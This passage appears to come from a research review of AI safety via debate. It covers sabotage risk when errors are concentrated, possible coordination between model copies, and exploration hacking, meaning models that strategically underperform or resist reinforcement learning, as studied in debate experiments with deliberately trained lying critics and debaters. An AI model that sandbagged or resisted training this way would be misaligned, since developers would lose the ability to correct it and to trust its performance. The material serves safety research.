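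The fourth claim also depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 1% of them are bad on average, and successful sabotage needs at least 25 bad actions. If the errors were independent, fewer than 1 run in 10,000 would contain that many. But an agent that took 250 bad actions in one run and none in the next 24 would have the same 1% average. Resetting the data centre makes it harder for runs to coordinate, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

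They don't think current techniques can support a strong argument of this kind, but they suggest that debate could still help if developers used it on carefully contained systems doing alignment research before building more dangerous ones. The third and fourth claims both fail in high-stakes settings, where a few errors could be disastrous.

### Models that avoid what training would reward

The first claim, that the debaters play about as well as they can, may be false because of exploration hacking. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) defines this as a model strategically changing what it tries during reinforcement learning to influence the result. Training can strengthen only the responses a model produces. If a critic never used a certain good counterargument, it would never be rewarded for it, so training wouldn't make that counterargument more common.

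Jang and colleagues trained models to underperform on selected biosecurity or AI research tasks. Some kept underperforming through further reinforcement learning meant to restore the ability, while still doing well on related tasks. Monitors could detect simple versions of the behaviour, whether they read the models' reasoning or saw only their actions. Training the models to imitate examples of good performance quickly restored the ability. Leading models that had not been trained to underperform sometimes reasoned about holding back when they learned enough about their training, but they were much less likely to act on it. The experiments show that models can resist training, but are weaker evidence that they will do so without being taught to.

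Brown, Kirch and colleagues looked for the same problem in debate. In a one-round version, a frozen model lied on half of a set of multiple-choice questions, and a critic had to say whether it agreed. The researchers had first trained the critic to accept false answers about health, and it caught only 8% of them. During reinforcement learning, when the critic accepted such a lie, an artificial judge penalized it with probability c. The critic always earned 1 for being right and an average of 1 − c for accepting the lie, so a judge with c = 0.1 provided a tenth of the incentive to reject the lie that a perfect judge would.

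The critic recovered more slowly with weaker judges. Even with a perfect judge, it caught only 74% of the lies after more than 6,000 updates, though it was still improving. A critic without the special training reached about 90% much sooner. Two real model judges did slightly worse than artificial judges that caught lies equally often, possibly because the real judges kept making mistakes on the same questions.

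In a second experiment, both debaters started from a model trained to give wrong answers on every subject, and their prompt told them to keep doing so only on health questions. Debate training restored accuracy on the other subjects, but recovery on health was much slower, and longer debates slowed it further. The judges usually noticed and penalized the debaters' attempts to resist training, and the debaters agreed with each other less often on health questions than on others, so the slow recovery was weaker evidence of successful resistance than it first appeared.

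Brown and colleagues think the instruction kept improvement on other subjects from carrying over to health. Health questions made up only about 14% of training, so the model got little direct practice on them. When the researchers raised the share to half, accuracy recovered equally fast on health and on the other subjects. When they removed the instruction, training on other subjects alone almost restored accuracy on health.

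Buhl and colleagues want "exploration guarantees", evidence that debaters aren't passing up large rewards. One of their ideas is to freeze the proposer and keep training the critic. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, the critic probably has few good attacks left to find. They don't yet know how to get a reliable guarantee, and a guarantee would help only with a good judge, because a debater that explores more thoroughly will also find more of a bad judge's errors. Balancing the training questions is simpler, but it worked for Brown and colleagues because they had chosen the subject themselves. A developer would first have to discover which subjects the model was avoiding.
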